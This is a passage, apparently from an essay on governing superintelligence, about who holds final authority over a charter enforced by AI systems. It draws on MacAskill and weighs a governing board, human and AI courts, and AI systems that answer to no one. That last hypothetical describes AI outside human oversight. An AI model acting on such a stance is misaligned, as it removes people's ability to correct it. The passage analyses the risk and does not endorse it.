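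Someone would also need the final say on what the charter means when it is unclear. MacAskill observes that in a project to build superintelligence, the obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then also decide any changes to the AI's constitution. If the charter's AI systems answered to such a board, its members could do what the judges in Honduras did, and the citizens could no longer rely on soldiers who might refuse to obey. If the AI systems answered to nobody, the citizens would have to hope that, after thousands of years, the systems still understood a vote as the founders did. Dividing the final say among several courts, some human and some AI, would make it harder for one group to take control of the charter, but also harder for two-thirds of the citizens to get an honest amendment enforced.
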